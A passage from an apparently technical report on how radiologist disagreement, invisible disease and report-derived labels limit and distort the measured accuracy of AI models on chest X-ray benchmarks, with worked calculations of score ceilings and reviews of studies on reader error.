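These rates also average over readers of unequal skill. Potchen (2000), in *Measuring performance in chest radiography*, showed the same 60 X-rays to 162 people, who rated each one on a five-point scale, and drew ROC curves from the ratings. Performance varied significantly from person to person. Board-certified radiologists as a group did better than radiology residents and doctors from other specialties. A model that matches the group's average could still perform much worse than its best readers.

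### Why error rates range from under 1% to over 30%

Papers on radiology often give an error rate of about 30%, while hospitals that check their radiologists' work usually find errors in a few percent of cases or fewer, and both figures can be right.

The higher figure, 30% to 33%, goes back to Garland's work in the 1940s, but papers use it for three different quantities. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, give it as the error rate on abnormal films, 33%, judged against the consensus of a group of experts. They put the error rate at about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives a 30% rate of discrepancy between readers. Only the
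third quantity requires proof of disease. Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Read*, write that radiologists miss about 33% of significant abnormalities in cases with confirmed disease.

Much of the gap in error rates comes from the choice of denominator. Suppose 120 of 1,000 films are abnormal, and a reader misses 30% of those and raises no false alarms. The reader makes 36 errors, which is 30% of the abnormal films but 3.6% of all films. Test sets contain a much higher share of abnormal films. The set James used in *Measuring performance in the interpretation of chest radiographs* had 30 films, 19 of them abnormal. The same reader, still missing 30% of abnormal films, would be wrong on 19% of that set.

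The denominator is only part of the explanation, because this reader would be wrong on 15% of all films in a hospital where half were abnormal. Everyday abnormalities are probably also easier to spot, on average, than those in test sets. Many are large or already known from an earlier film, and researchers have little reason to fill a test with cases that everyone gets right.

The reference standard differs too. Routine peer review relies on a colleague's opinion, and colleagues can flag only what they notice. A second reader who also missed 30% of abnormalities, independently of the first, would catch about 25 of the 36 errors in the example. A colleague who tended to overlook the same faint shadows as the first reader would catch fewer.

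Actual peer review finds fewer still. Many American departments use RADPEER, in which a radiologist reviews an old examination and its report, then scores the report from 1 (agreement) to 4. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 29,044 examinations of various kinds from a private outpatient practice. Reviewers disagreed with 0.69% of the reports and considered the disagreement clinically significant in 0.42% of all reports. Three quarters of the disagreements were over missed diagnoses. In an earlier pilot, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, reviewers found 4 significant discrepancies in 611 radiographs, or 0.7%.

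Readers disagree much more when they do not start from a colleague's report. Brady cites a 1999 study by Robinson and colleagues in which two readers of emergency X-rays had major disagreements in 5% to 9% of cases. The researchers translated this into an error rate of 3% to 6% for each reader. A reviewer who sees the finished report may be inclined to accept it, and may not want to mark down a colleague.

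Reviewers from outside the department find more errors than colleagues do. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3% to 4% of examinations, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figure covers all types of imaging, and plain X-rays had among the lowest error rates.

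Radiologists disagree on how to score a discrepancy even after someone has pointed it out. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists applied the RADPEER scale to the same cases, each with a description of the alleged discrepancy. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.11), and in 20 cases they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

| Source | What counts as an error | Share of what? | Rate |
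|---|---|---|---|
| Garland, as Waite and colleagues report it | Departure from an expert consensus | Abnormal films | 33% |
| Quekel | Tumor visible in retrospect | Patients with proven cancer and a nodule on X-ray | 19% |
| Robinson, as Brady reports it | Estimate from major disagreements between two readers | All emergency X-rays in the study | 3–6% |
| American Medical Foundation | Significant error, according to outside reviewers | All examinations reviewed | 3–4% |
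| *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* | Significant discrepancy, according to a colleague | All X-rays reviewed | 0.7% |

An AI model's error rate on a test set full of abnormal films is therefore comparable, if at all, to the 33% in the first row. Comparing it with a hospital's 4% or 0.7% would make the model look far worse than it is.

### Evidence missing from the image

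Some diseases leave no usable sign on a chest X-ray. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, measured how often this happened at a hospital in Ankara. Radiologists identified 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans, then looked for each one on an X-ray of the same patient. The X-ray had been taken within 14 days of the scan, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. They judged that 1,592 of the abnormalities (44.6%) did not show on the X-ray.

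| Finding on CT | Number not visible on X-ray | Share not visible | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 588 | 75% | Smaller than 6 mm |
| Fracture | 109 | 46% | – |
| Airspace disease (edema, collapsed lung tissue, opacity) | 697 | 38% | Thin bands or small areas of collapse |
| Pleural effusion | 192 | 28.5% | Little fluid |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 23% | Little air |

Much of the figure for nodules comes from the team's rule that every nodule under 6 mm counted as not visible. The team based this rule partly on an experiment with artificial nodules in a model chest, where radiologists found 82% of the 10 mm nodules but only 14% of the 5 mm ones. Excluding the 433 nodules below the cutoff, 155 of the remaining 350 (44%) were not visible.

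Even so, the results are only a rough guide to what the radiographs showed. The radiologists had seen the CT scan before looking for each abnormality on the radiograph, so they probably called some things visible that they would not have found unaided. But the "not visible" group also included small, clinically unimportant findings, some of which may have been perceptible. The team decided by consensus what was visible and did not measure how often its members disagreed.

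If a tumor has not changed the image, neither a person nor a model can detect it from the radiograph, however well trained they are. The image limit is the best accuracy that any person or model could achieve from the information in a radiograph. The Ankara figures do not determine this limit exactly, because people judged what was visible, and a model might detect a pattern too faint for the eye.

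A model can also have less evidence than the radiologist had. Neither of the commercial AI tools in the Ankara study could use a side view. Vutukuri and colleagues resized every X-ray to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels before their model analyzed it, which could blur or erase small details. Developers can remove these limits, unlike those set by the physics of the X-ray.

### Looking, recognizing and deciding

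Readers also miss abnormalities that are visible in the image. Researchers who record eye movements sort these misses by how long the reader looked at the spot. Waite and colleagues define a search error as one where the reader's gaze never settles on the abnormality. In a recognition error, the gaze settles there too briefly for the reader to take in the features. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough but dismisses the abnormality. The cutoff between a brief look and a long one is half a second to one second, depending on the type of image.

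Much of this work began with a 1978 study by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody, in which radiologists searched chest films for nodules. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) summarizes the main result. In 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked near enough to the nodule to have a good chance of seeing it. In the other 70%, the radiologist looked at the nodule but did not report it.

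The same group tried to make radiologists search the whole film by cutting each one into six sections and showing the sections one at a time. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they viewed whole films, which suggests that incomplete search is not the main problem. They also reported 37% more false positives. Carmody and colleagues concluded that readers need to compare a spot with the rest of the chest to judge whether it differs from that patient's normal vessels and ribs.

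Two further experiments in the 1981 paper support this idea. In one, three experienced viewers looked directly at the place where a nodule might be while a film appeared for up to 480 milliseconds. Detection improved as exposure increased to about 180 milliseconds, but not beyond that. The viewers recognized all of the most visible nodules but only about half of the least visible.

In the other experiment, four radiologists searched films freely while a device tracked their eyes. They often looked at a nodule, moved to another part of the chest and then looked back. They did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. On normal films, fewer than 2% of eye movements fitted this pattern. The radiologists had apparently noticed most of the nodules they failed to report, and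 rejected them. The nodules were artificial, added to copies of only two people's X-rays, and each radiologist saw the same ten images six times, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary reading.

In *Detection or decision errors*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan had seven radiologists read 120 X-rays containing 81 nodules, which were 5 to 20 mm across and had been confirmed by radiologists' reports. The seven missed 27% of the nodules. Eye tracking of four of them, on a subset of the images, showed that they had looked at every nodule they missed. They looked at these for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as at the nodules they reported. In 65% of the misses, they looked for more than a second.

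Manning and colleagues also calculated how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, contrast, edges and background. This measure hardly predicted whether radiologists would report the nodule. In Quekel's study, by contrast, missed tumors were much smaller than detected ones and far more likely to overlap other structures. The two findings may be compatible, because the tumors in Quekel's study varied more in size, and half of the detected ones measured at least 40 mm. Among nodules that are all small, differences in size may matter less than whether the reader mistakes the nodule for a blood vessel.

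The radiologists in Manning's experiment knew they were looking for nodules and could ignore everything else. In ordinary work, radiologists also have to check the heart, bones and tubes, so they probably make more search errors than they did in this experiment. Gaze is also an indirect measure, because a reader who looks at the right place for a long time may be thinking about the rib on top of the nodule instead of the nodule itself.

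A program can process the whole image every time, so it need not make search errors. The gain is likely to be limited, because search errors accounted for only 30% of the misses in the 1978 study and none in Manning's. It is harder to tell whether a machine could avoid recognition and decision errors. A better-trained model might distinguish nodules from vessels more reliably than a radiologist does. But where the two look almost identical on a flat image, any reader can miss fewer nodules only by raising more false alarms, so the difficulty is part of the image limit.

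It is hard to test whether software can find the abnormalities that radiologists miss. Vutukuri and colleagues built a tool that compares a radiologist's markings with its own and points out regions the radiologist may have missed. They found no public collection of real misses, so they simulated them by deleting the mark for an abnormality in about 30% of the abnormal images. The tool found 78% of the abnormalities whose marks had been deleted, and 44% of its suggestions were correct. But a radiologist had originally marked each of these abnormalities, so they were probably easier to find than the ones radiologists actually miss.

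### Stopping early and getting tired

Finding one abnormality can lead a radiologist to stop looking for others, a problem known as satisfaction of search. A reader might report pneumonia in one lung and miss a small nodule in the other. Brady describes a 2014 study in which Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors that came up at case conferences in a US Army medical center, more than half of them in plain X-rays. They attributed 22% of the errors to satisfaction of search. In another 42%, the radiologist had not reported a visible abnormality, and the study gave no more specific cause. Faulty reasoning about a finding the radiologist had seen accounted for 9%, and too much trust in an earlier report for 6%.

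These shares are uncertain because reviewers assigned the causes after learning what the radiologist had missed. A missed nodule on a film with pneumonia fits the description of satisfaction of search, but the radiologist might have missed the same nodule on an otherwise clear film. To separate the two, researchers would have to show readers the same abnormality with and without a second one. The cases that reach a conference are also not a random sample of errors.

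Fatigue has a similar effect, at least on some readers. Waite and colleagues cite an experiment in which residents found fewer nodules on CT scans after a day of reading, while fully trained radiologists did as well as before. In another, radiologists who had worked overnight missed more fractures on bone X-rays, reported more that weren't there, and took longer to look at the fractures. Neither experiment used chest X-rays, so the size of the effect there is unclear.

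AI models do not tire, and a model that scores each finding separately still scores the others after detecting one. But a vision-language model trained to write reports like those of radiologists may learn to leave out a second abnormality if their reports tend to do so.

### Thresholds, words and background knowledge

Two readers who see the same thing on an X-ray can still give different answers because they use different thresholds. No natural cutoff separates a normal heart from an enlarged one, and fluid builds up in the lungs gradually. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues distinguish findings like these, which are difficult because readers must choose a threshold, from findings that are hard to detect and findings with vague names, such as "opacity".

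A model also needs a threshold, which its developer can adjust. Disagreement among radiologists over thresholds is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can detect abnormalities, but it can still lower the model's score. If the radiologists who made the answer key ignored slight enlargement of the heart, a model that measures every heart correctly but reports slight enlargement will lose points. Adjusting its threshold would recover some of those points, provided the radiologists were consistent.

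Vague words such as "infiltrate" cause a problem in the labels used to score the model, so improving the model's ability to read X-rays can't fix it. The model can learn which word a particular group of radiologists prefers, but this only helps it match their labels, not detect disease.

Readers also differ in how much they know about the patient. Brady cites a 1997 study by Tudor and colleagues in which five experienced radiologists read a mixture of normal and abnormal X-rays, first without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Knowing more about the patient may also help the treating doctors. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* compared readings of 121 emergency patients' X-rays with diagnoses made by three physicians using set criteria. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 69.0%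 and a specificity of 77.8%. The treating doctors, who were not chosen for their skill at reading images, had 70.7% and 85.7%. With so few patients the difference could be due to chance, but the radiologists showed no clear advantage.

A model that receives only the image lacks this information. Developers of vision-language models can supply much of it, because these models can accept the patient's history along with the X-ray, and some can compare several images. If developers leave it out, the model may lose points on details that nobody could have worked out from the image alone.

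## How does disagreement limit a model's score?

If the errors in an answer key are random, a short calculation gives their effect on a model's score. The result changes when readers tend to make the same errors, as they do with faint or hidden disease.

### A key with random errors

Suppose a benchmark asks one yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether there is fluid around the lung. If every question has a true answer and the answer key is wrong on a share $e$ of the images, a perfect model scores $1-e$, because it matches the key only on the other images.

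An imperfect model can match the key in two ways: by being right where the key is right, or wrong where the key is wrong. (With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same.) Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, and assume that the model errs just as often where the key is wrong as where it is right. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

Errors in the answer key shrink the measured differences between models. If the key is wrong on 10% of images, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86% and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%, so the measured gap is eight points instead of ten.

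Nobody can count a key's errors without knowing the truth, but the agreement between two readers gives an estimate. Assume that the readers are equally accurate, that each has the same chance $e$ of error on every image, and that one reader's errors are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $A$ is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

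If the two readers agree on 80% of images, $e$ is about 0.113. (The equation's other solution, 0.887, would mean that both readers are usually wrong.) A perfect model would score 88.7% on an answer key written by one of these readers, while the other reader would score 80%.

The second reader scores lower than a perfect model would because both readers' errors count against the second reader's score. On about 10% of images the key is wrong and the second reader is right, and on another 10% the reverse is true. A perfect model loses points only where the key is wrong, so a model can score higher than the rate at which the two readers agree. A model that scores 80% on this key is about as accurate as the readers, while one that scores 85% is right about 95% of the time and is considerably more accurate than the person who wrote the key.

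Adding readers quickly raises the score a perfect model would get, as long as the readers' errors are unrelated. The majority of three readers is wrong only when at least two err, which happens on a share $3e^2(1-e)+e^3$ of the images. With $e$ at 0.113, that is 3.5%, so a perfect model would score 96.5%. With five readers, it would score 98.8%.

| Agreement between two readers | Error rate of each reader | Perfect model's score on one reader's key | Perfect model's score on a three-reader majority |
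|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 81.3% |

The third reader only needs to see the images on which the first two disagree, because two matching answers make a majority. At 80% agreement, a three-reader key therefore takes 2.2 readings per image. A fourth reader of the same ability would score 86% on the majority key, compared with 80% on a single reader's key. This means a model's percentage on one kind of key can't be compared with a radiologist's percentage on another.

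### Rare findings

A model's maximum sensitivity score can be far lower than its maximum accuracy score. Suppose 5% of 10,000 radiographs show a finding, and the answer key comes from a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key: yes | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Key: no | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

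A perfect model answers yes on exactly the 500 images that show the finding. The key has 875 positives, and the model matches only 400 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 46%. Its accuracy is still 94%, because most of the images are negative and the key is usually right about those. Its F1 score is 58%, and its AUC is 0.72, which most people would consider mediocre.

The perfect model's measured sensitivity is low mainly because of the reader's false alarms. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to 9,500 images, so it produces 475 false positives, which is more than the number of true positives. Raising the reader's specificity to 99% would raise the model's measured sensitivity to 81%, while raising the reader's sensitivity to 100% would raise it only to 51%. If half of the images showed the finding, the model's measured sensitivity would be 94% even with the reader's original error rates.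 A radiologist whose readings make a usable answer key for a test set with many diseased patients can therefore make a poor one for a screening population.

Hui and Walter described this effect in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). They point out that researchers who ignore a standard test's false positives will overestimate how many cases a new test misses. They give the example of computer diagnosis, whose error rate looks too high when researchers assume the physician's diagnosis is correct.

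### Errors that readers share

The calculations so far assume that readers' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely when two people read the same X-ray. A tumor behind the heart is hard for both to see. In Yerushalmy's model of the 1940s tuberculosis films, all the misses occur among the 41 less obvious of the 62 cases. With an average miss rate of 18.5%, two readers with unrelated errors would both miss 3.4% of cases, but in the model they both miss 5.2%.

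Stronger overlap can make the formula for $e$ badly wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are so easy that every reader gets them right. The other 100 contain a faint nodule, which each reader has a 30% chance of reporting. Two readers agree on all the easy images and on 58 of the faint ones, usually because both missed the nodule, so their overall agreement is 95.8%. The formula converts this into an error rate of 2.1% and a score of 97.9% for a perfect model. But each reader is wrong on 7% of the images, so a perfect model would score 93% against one reader's answers, less than the 95.8% a second reader would get.

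In this case, adding readers makes the answer key worse. The majority of three readers would report only 22% of the faint nodules, and a perfect model's score would fall to 92.2%. With a very large panel, the score would approach 90%. Voting removes errors that vary from reader to reader, but it makes the key more likely to contain the errors that most readers make.

A model can score higher on this key by copying the readers' habits. Developers often train models on the same kind of labels they test them on, so a model could learn that readers usually don't report faint shadows like these. If it answered no on all 100 faint images, it would score 97% on a single reader's key, four points higher than the perfect model, even though it would miss every faint nodule and its true accuracy would be 90%.

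To calculate the score ceiling in general, let $p$ be the share of readers who would say yes to a given image, and suppose the key's answer comes from one reader chosen at random. A model that answers yes has a probability $p$ of matching the key, and a model that answers no has a probability $1-p$. The best it can do is to give the more popular answer, so

$$\text{score ceiling} = \text{average over images of } \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

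This formula does not include the correct answer for each image. A model that is always right reaches the ceiling only if, on every image, at least half of the readers would be right. This condition held in the first example, where each reader had an 11.3% chance of error on each image, but not in the example with faint nodules.

Two readers agree on an image with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never more than $\max(p, 1-p)$, the score ceiling for that image. The overall ceiling therefore cannot be lower than the average agreement. For a given level of agreement, the ceiling is highest when every image is equally hard, as in the earlier table. If readers agree on 80% of images, the ceiling against one reader's answers is between 80% and 88.7%. It is exactly 80% if readers are unanimous on 60% of the images and evenly split on the rest. This range holds if readers judge each image independently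 and the model cannot tell which reader wrote the answer. A model that recognized a hospital from the markers on its films, and had learned how that hospital's radiologists read, could score higher.

#### Too few readers

Narrowing the range requires knowing $p$ for each image, and a ceiling estimated from only a few readings is too high on average. Suppose readers would split evenly on an image, so its true ceiling is 50%. Three readers will be unanimous a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 100%, and will split two to one the rest of the time, giving an estimate of 67%. The average estimate is 75%. With only one reader, the estimate is always 100%.

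*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that the estimated limit can depend heavily on the method used to calculate it. The data were short texts, each labeled by emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With seven emotion categories, a simple estimate put the lowest possible error rate at 25.8%, and a method that corrects for the small number of labels put it at 39.1%. The classifier under test had an error rate of 38.8%, so it had plenty of room to improve under the first estimate but had already reached the limit under the second. Across all the methods, including some that tried to remove careless labels, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%.

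A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty ceiling estimate or leaked test labels rather than superhuman ability. The only claim that held under every method was that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable. Estimates for chest X-rays would face the same problem, because most of the CheXthought images with more than one reading had just two.

### The dispute over agreement as an upper limit

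Many researchers have treated agreement between people as the highest score a machine can achieve. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this idea in research on language processing. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service found no source either.

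Boguslav and Cohen then looked for counterexamples and found six papers describing 20 systems whose scores were higher than the agreement between people. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84. Some of these comparisons are unclear because most of the papers measured the systems with F1, while researchers commonly measure agreement with kappa. For the two readers in the first section of this report, kappa was 0.48 and F1 was 0.57 on the same answers. Boguslav and Cohen reply that kappa and F1 are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero. This is often true when people mark phrases in a text, but not when they answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays.

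Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem by using the same measures for annotator agreement and model performance in a simulation. Two artificial annotators labeled each case yes or no, with a probability that depended on a single number describing the case. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each annotator. On 100 new cases, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The corresponding kappa values were 0.16 and 0.35.

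The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators' answers varied at random around that answer. It could also do better when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The main exception was when the annotators used information that the model did not have, and that information mattered enough for the model to score below the level of human agreement. This may often apply to chest X-rays, since the radiologist who writes a report usually has the patient's history and earlier films.

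Richie and colleagues suggest that the belief has lasted because older models were usually too crude to match human agreement, models tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more, and the belief made models look closer to perfect. The belief can also be expensive. The developers of one well-known language benchmark collected new labels partly because models had reached human agreement on the older ones.

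Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, defend a weaker claim, that agreement between annotators approximates an upper limit on a model's score. Their classifier came close to that level in three of their datasets and fell short of it in three others. The first result has two possible explanations, and the level of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which is right. If people disagree mostly on cases where opinion is evenly split, the ceiling is close to the level of agreement. But a model will also score near that level if it labels cases about as well as another annotator would, and a better model might score higher.

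#### What a score above agreement proves

A model that beats human agreement may be more accurate than the people, or it may only be better at predicting their answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, give conditions under which the model must be more accurate. They prove that when there are many readers, their average true accuracy is at most about $\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is their rate of agreement, provided that one reader is no less likely to be right when another is right. With 80% agreement, the limit is 89.4%. They also prove that a model's score on the key is no higher than its true accuracy, provided that, on cases where the key is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the key's error. If both conditions hold and the score is above $\sqrt{A}$, the model is more accurate than the average reader. They conclude that some models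 for judging the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another, had probably passed this test.

The second condition fails for a model that copies the readers' habits. In the example with faint nodules, $\sqrt{A}$ is 97.9%. On a key made from the majority of five readers, the model that ignores every faint nodule would score 98.4% and pass. But it is right on only 90% of the images, while the average reader is right on 93%. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier may have learned the noise in the dataset if it does better than a realistic simulation of a person.

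Some recent papers report how closely a typical person agrees with others separately from the highest score a model could reach. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) compared language models with the average ratings of 304 people. It used two benchmarks, the correlation between a typical rater's answers and the average of the others, and the highest correlation an ideal model could reach with the average.

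A model can also score so far below the limit set by human disagreement that the disagreement explains little of the shortfall. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts how safe a street looks to people. Disagreement among the raters limited the possible correlation to 0.737, but the model reached only 0.262.

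### Estimating readers' errors without knowing the truth

Statisticians can estimate how often each reader is wrong even without correct answers to check against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced one method. It can start by treating the majority answer for each image as true and calculating every reader's error rates from that. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each image is to show the finding, giving more weight to the more reliable readers, and recalculates the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true class of each image is hidden.

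Estimating each reader's error rates requires at least three readers unless the researchers add assumptions. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain why in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Two readers' yes-or-no answers fall into four combinations, which provide three independent pieces of information. But there are five unknowns: each reader's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the finding is. Three readers provide seven pieces of information for seven unknowns. The earlier estimate of $e$ needed only two readers because it assumed all the error rates were equal.

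Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had recorded whether each film showed thickening of the pleura. At least one reader saw it in 179 men, but all three saw it in only 34. Using the method, Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had it. The last two rows of the table show how a perfect model would score on each reader's key, calculated from the published estimates.

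| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| Estimated specificity | 98.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Perfect model's accuracy on this reader's key | 97.7% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Perfect model's measured sensitivity on this reader's key | 80% | 51% | 81% |

Scored against the second reader's answers, a perfect model would seem to miss half the cases, even though that reader agreed with each of the others on 93% of the films. The sensitivity estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the finding.

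Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they used two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns and six pieces of information from which to estimate them. They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 3% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. In 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

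That success may not carry over to two radiologists. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that two tests' errors are unrelated if the tests have "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test", but two readings of one film have the same basis. A radiologist's error rates may also differ between populations, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease than people in a screening program, and advanced disease is easier to see.

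#### When the errors are related

The three-reader method depends on the same assumption of unrelated errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the method's estimates in closed form and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when the assumption fails. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and every reader reports the same 60 and misses the same 40. The method would estimate that 6% of patients have the disease and that no reader made an error, when in fact every reader has a sensitivity of 60%. A perfect model would score 96% against the readers' labels, because the 40 cases they missed would count as false alarms when the model detected them.

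Less extreme overlap has the same effect to a lesser degree. Walter and Irwig warn that it makes readers look more accurate than they are, and that it can make a competent reader look bad for not sharing the others' errors. This could have happened to the second reader in their example. They note that he might have been less accurate or used different criteria, but the results would also fit if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes.

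Researchers can test for overlap if they have four or more readers, but the test often fails to detect it, a weakness that van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues examined in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. More elaborate models allow for related errors, but researchers have to specify how the errors are related. According to a summary of their research by the National Institutes of Health, Dodd and Albert showed in 2004 that the answer depends on this choice and that the data can hardly ever show which choice is right. They later found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases largely removes the problem. For chest X-rays, CT scans could supply the truth for findings that CT shows reliably. The patients scanned would have to be a fair sample, since doctors order CT scans for some kinds of patients more than others.

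### The score ceiling and the image limit

The highest score a model can reach depends on the labels used to grade it. A hospital could raise that maximum by having more radiologists read each X-ray, but the extra readings wouldn't add information to the image, which separately limits what a radiologist or model can detect.

Either limit can be higher than the other. If two readers agree on only 80% of images because they are careless about a plainly visible finding, the ceiling on one reader's key is at most 88.7%, while the image limit is close to 100%. The reverse can happen with small nodules. In the Ankara study, 75% of the nodules found on CT did not show on the X-ray. If every reader reported exactly the visible ones, their key would be consistent, and a model could score 100% on it while detecting only a quarter of the nodules in the patients' lungs.

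The image limit has a formula of the same form as the score ceiling. Let $q$ be the share of patients with a given X-ray appearance who have the disease. The best possible accuracy is the average of $\max(q, 1-q)$. Here $q$ describes the patients, whereas $p$ describes what readers would say about an image. Suppose 30% of readers would report a nodule for a particular faint shadow, but 60% of patients with that shadow have one. If the answer key comes from X-ray readings, the best answer is no, which matches the key 70% of the time. If the key comes from accurate CT scans, the best answer is yes, which is right 60% of the time. A model trained to predict radiologists' readings would learn to answer no, and a model trained on CT results could learn to answer yes.

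If the key is perfectly accurate, the score ceiling equals the image limit. A disappointing score is hard to interpret when the key contains errors. Suppose a model scores 85% on a key with random errors on 11.3% of images. Its true accuracy is about 95%, as calculated earlier. The missing 5% could be errors that a better model would avoid or disease that no one can detect from the X-ray, and the score would be the same either way.

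## How reliable are the answer keys of chest X-ray benchmarks?

Some benchmark developers use software to extract labels from old radiology reports, which is cheap but introduces many errors. Others have several radiologists reread each image, which removes many individual mistakes but not the errors that most readers share.

### Labels extracted from reports

Three of the most widely used collections, ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, together hold more than 700,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions. For each collection, a program converted radiologists' written reports into lists of findings, so every label in the answer key depends on what one radiologist wrote on one occasion.

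*Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* explains how the CheXpert program, which the developers of MIMIC-CXR also used, labels X-ray reports. The program searches the summary at the end of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, covering 14 observations such as pneumonia. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, with positive as the default, then combines the mentions into one label per observation. If the report doesn't mention an observation, the label stays blank, and anyone who needs a yes or a no has to decide whether blank means no.

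Errors can enter when the radiologist writes the report and again when the program reads it.

#### What reports leave out

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites work by Olatunji and colleagues showing a large discrepancy between what radiologists see in an image and what they report. Radiologists usually record what matters for the immediate clinical question, and tend to leave out borderline findings and those that call for no action. For example, a radiologist checking the position of a feeding tube might notice an old rib fracture and not mention it. If the answer key treats unmentioned findings as absent, it counts a model's correct report of the fracture as an error.

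*VisualCheXbert* (2021) compared labels that radiologists assigned from reports with labels that radiologists assigned from the images. The two often differed, and labeling software could not have caused the differences, because radiologists had read the reports. The paper also describes a program that predicts the image labels from a report. On the CheXpert test set, its average F1 against the image labels was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of radiologists labeling the reports, and 0.14 higher than that of a common approach based on older rule-based software. The two gains are similar, so the older software matched the image labels roughly as well as the radiologists reading reports did. Most of the disagreement with the image labels in this experiment apparently arose before any software was involved.

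A program can outperform radiologists at this task because it isn't limited to what the report states. If reports that mention fluid in the lungs often come with images that show an enlarged heart, the program can learn to label the heart as enlarged even when the report mentions only the fluid. Such labels may be better on average, and *VisualCheXbert* suggests using them to train image models. They would be less suitable as an answer key, because some would be guesses about individual patients, and a model that had learned the same associations could match them without detecting the enlarged heart.

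#### What software gets wrong

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two board-certified radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images from each dataset for each of six labels. The radiologists marked whether they agreed with the label and, if not, proposed another.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR: agreement of first / second radiologist | CheXpert: agreement of first / second radiologist |
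|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |
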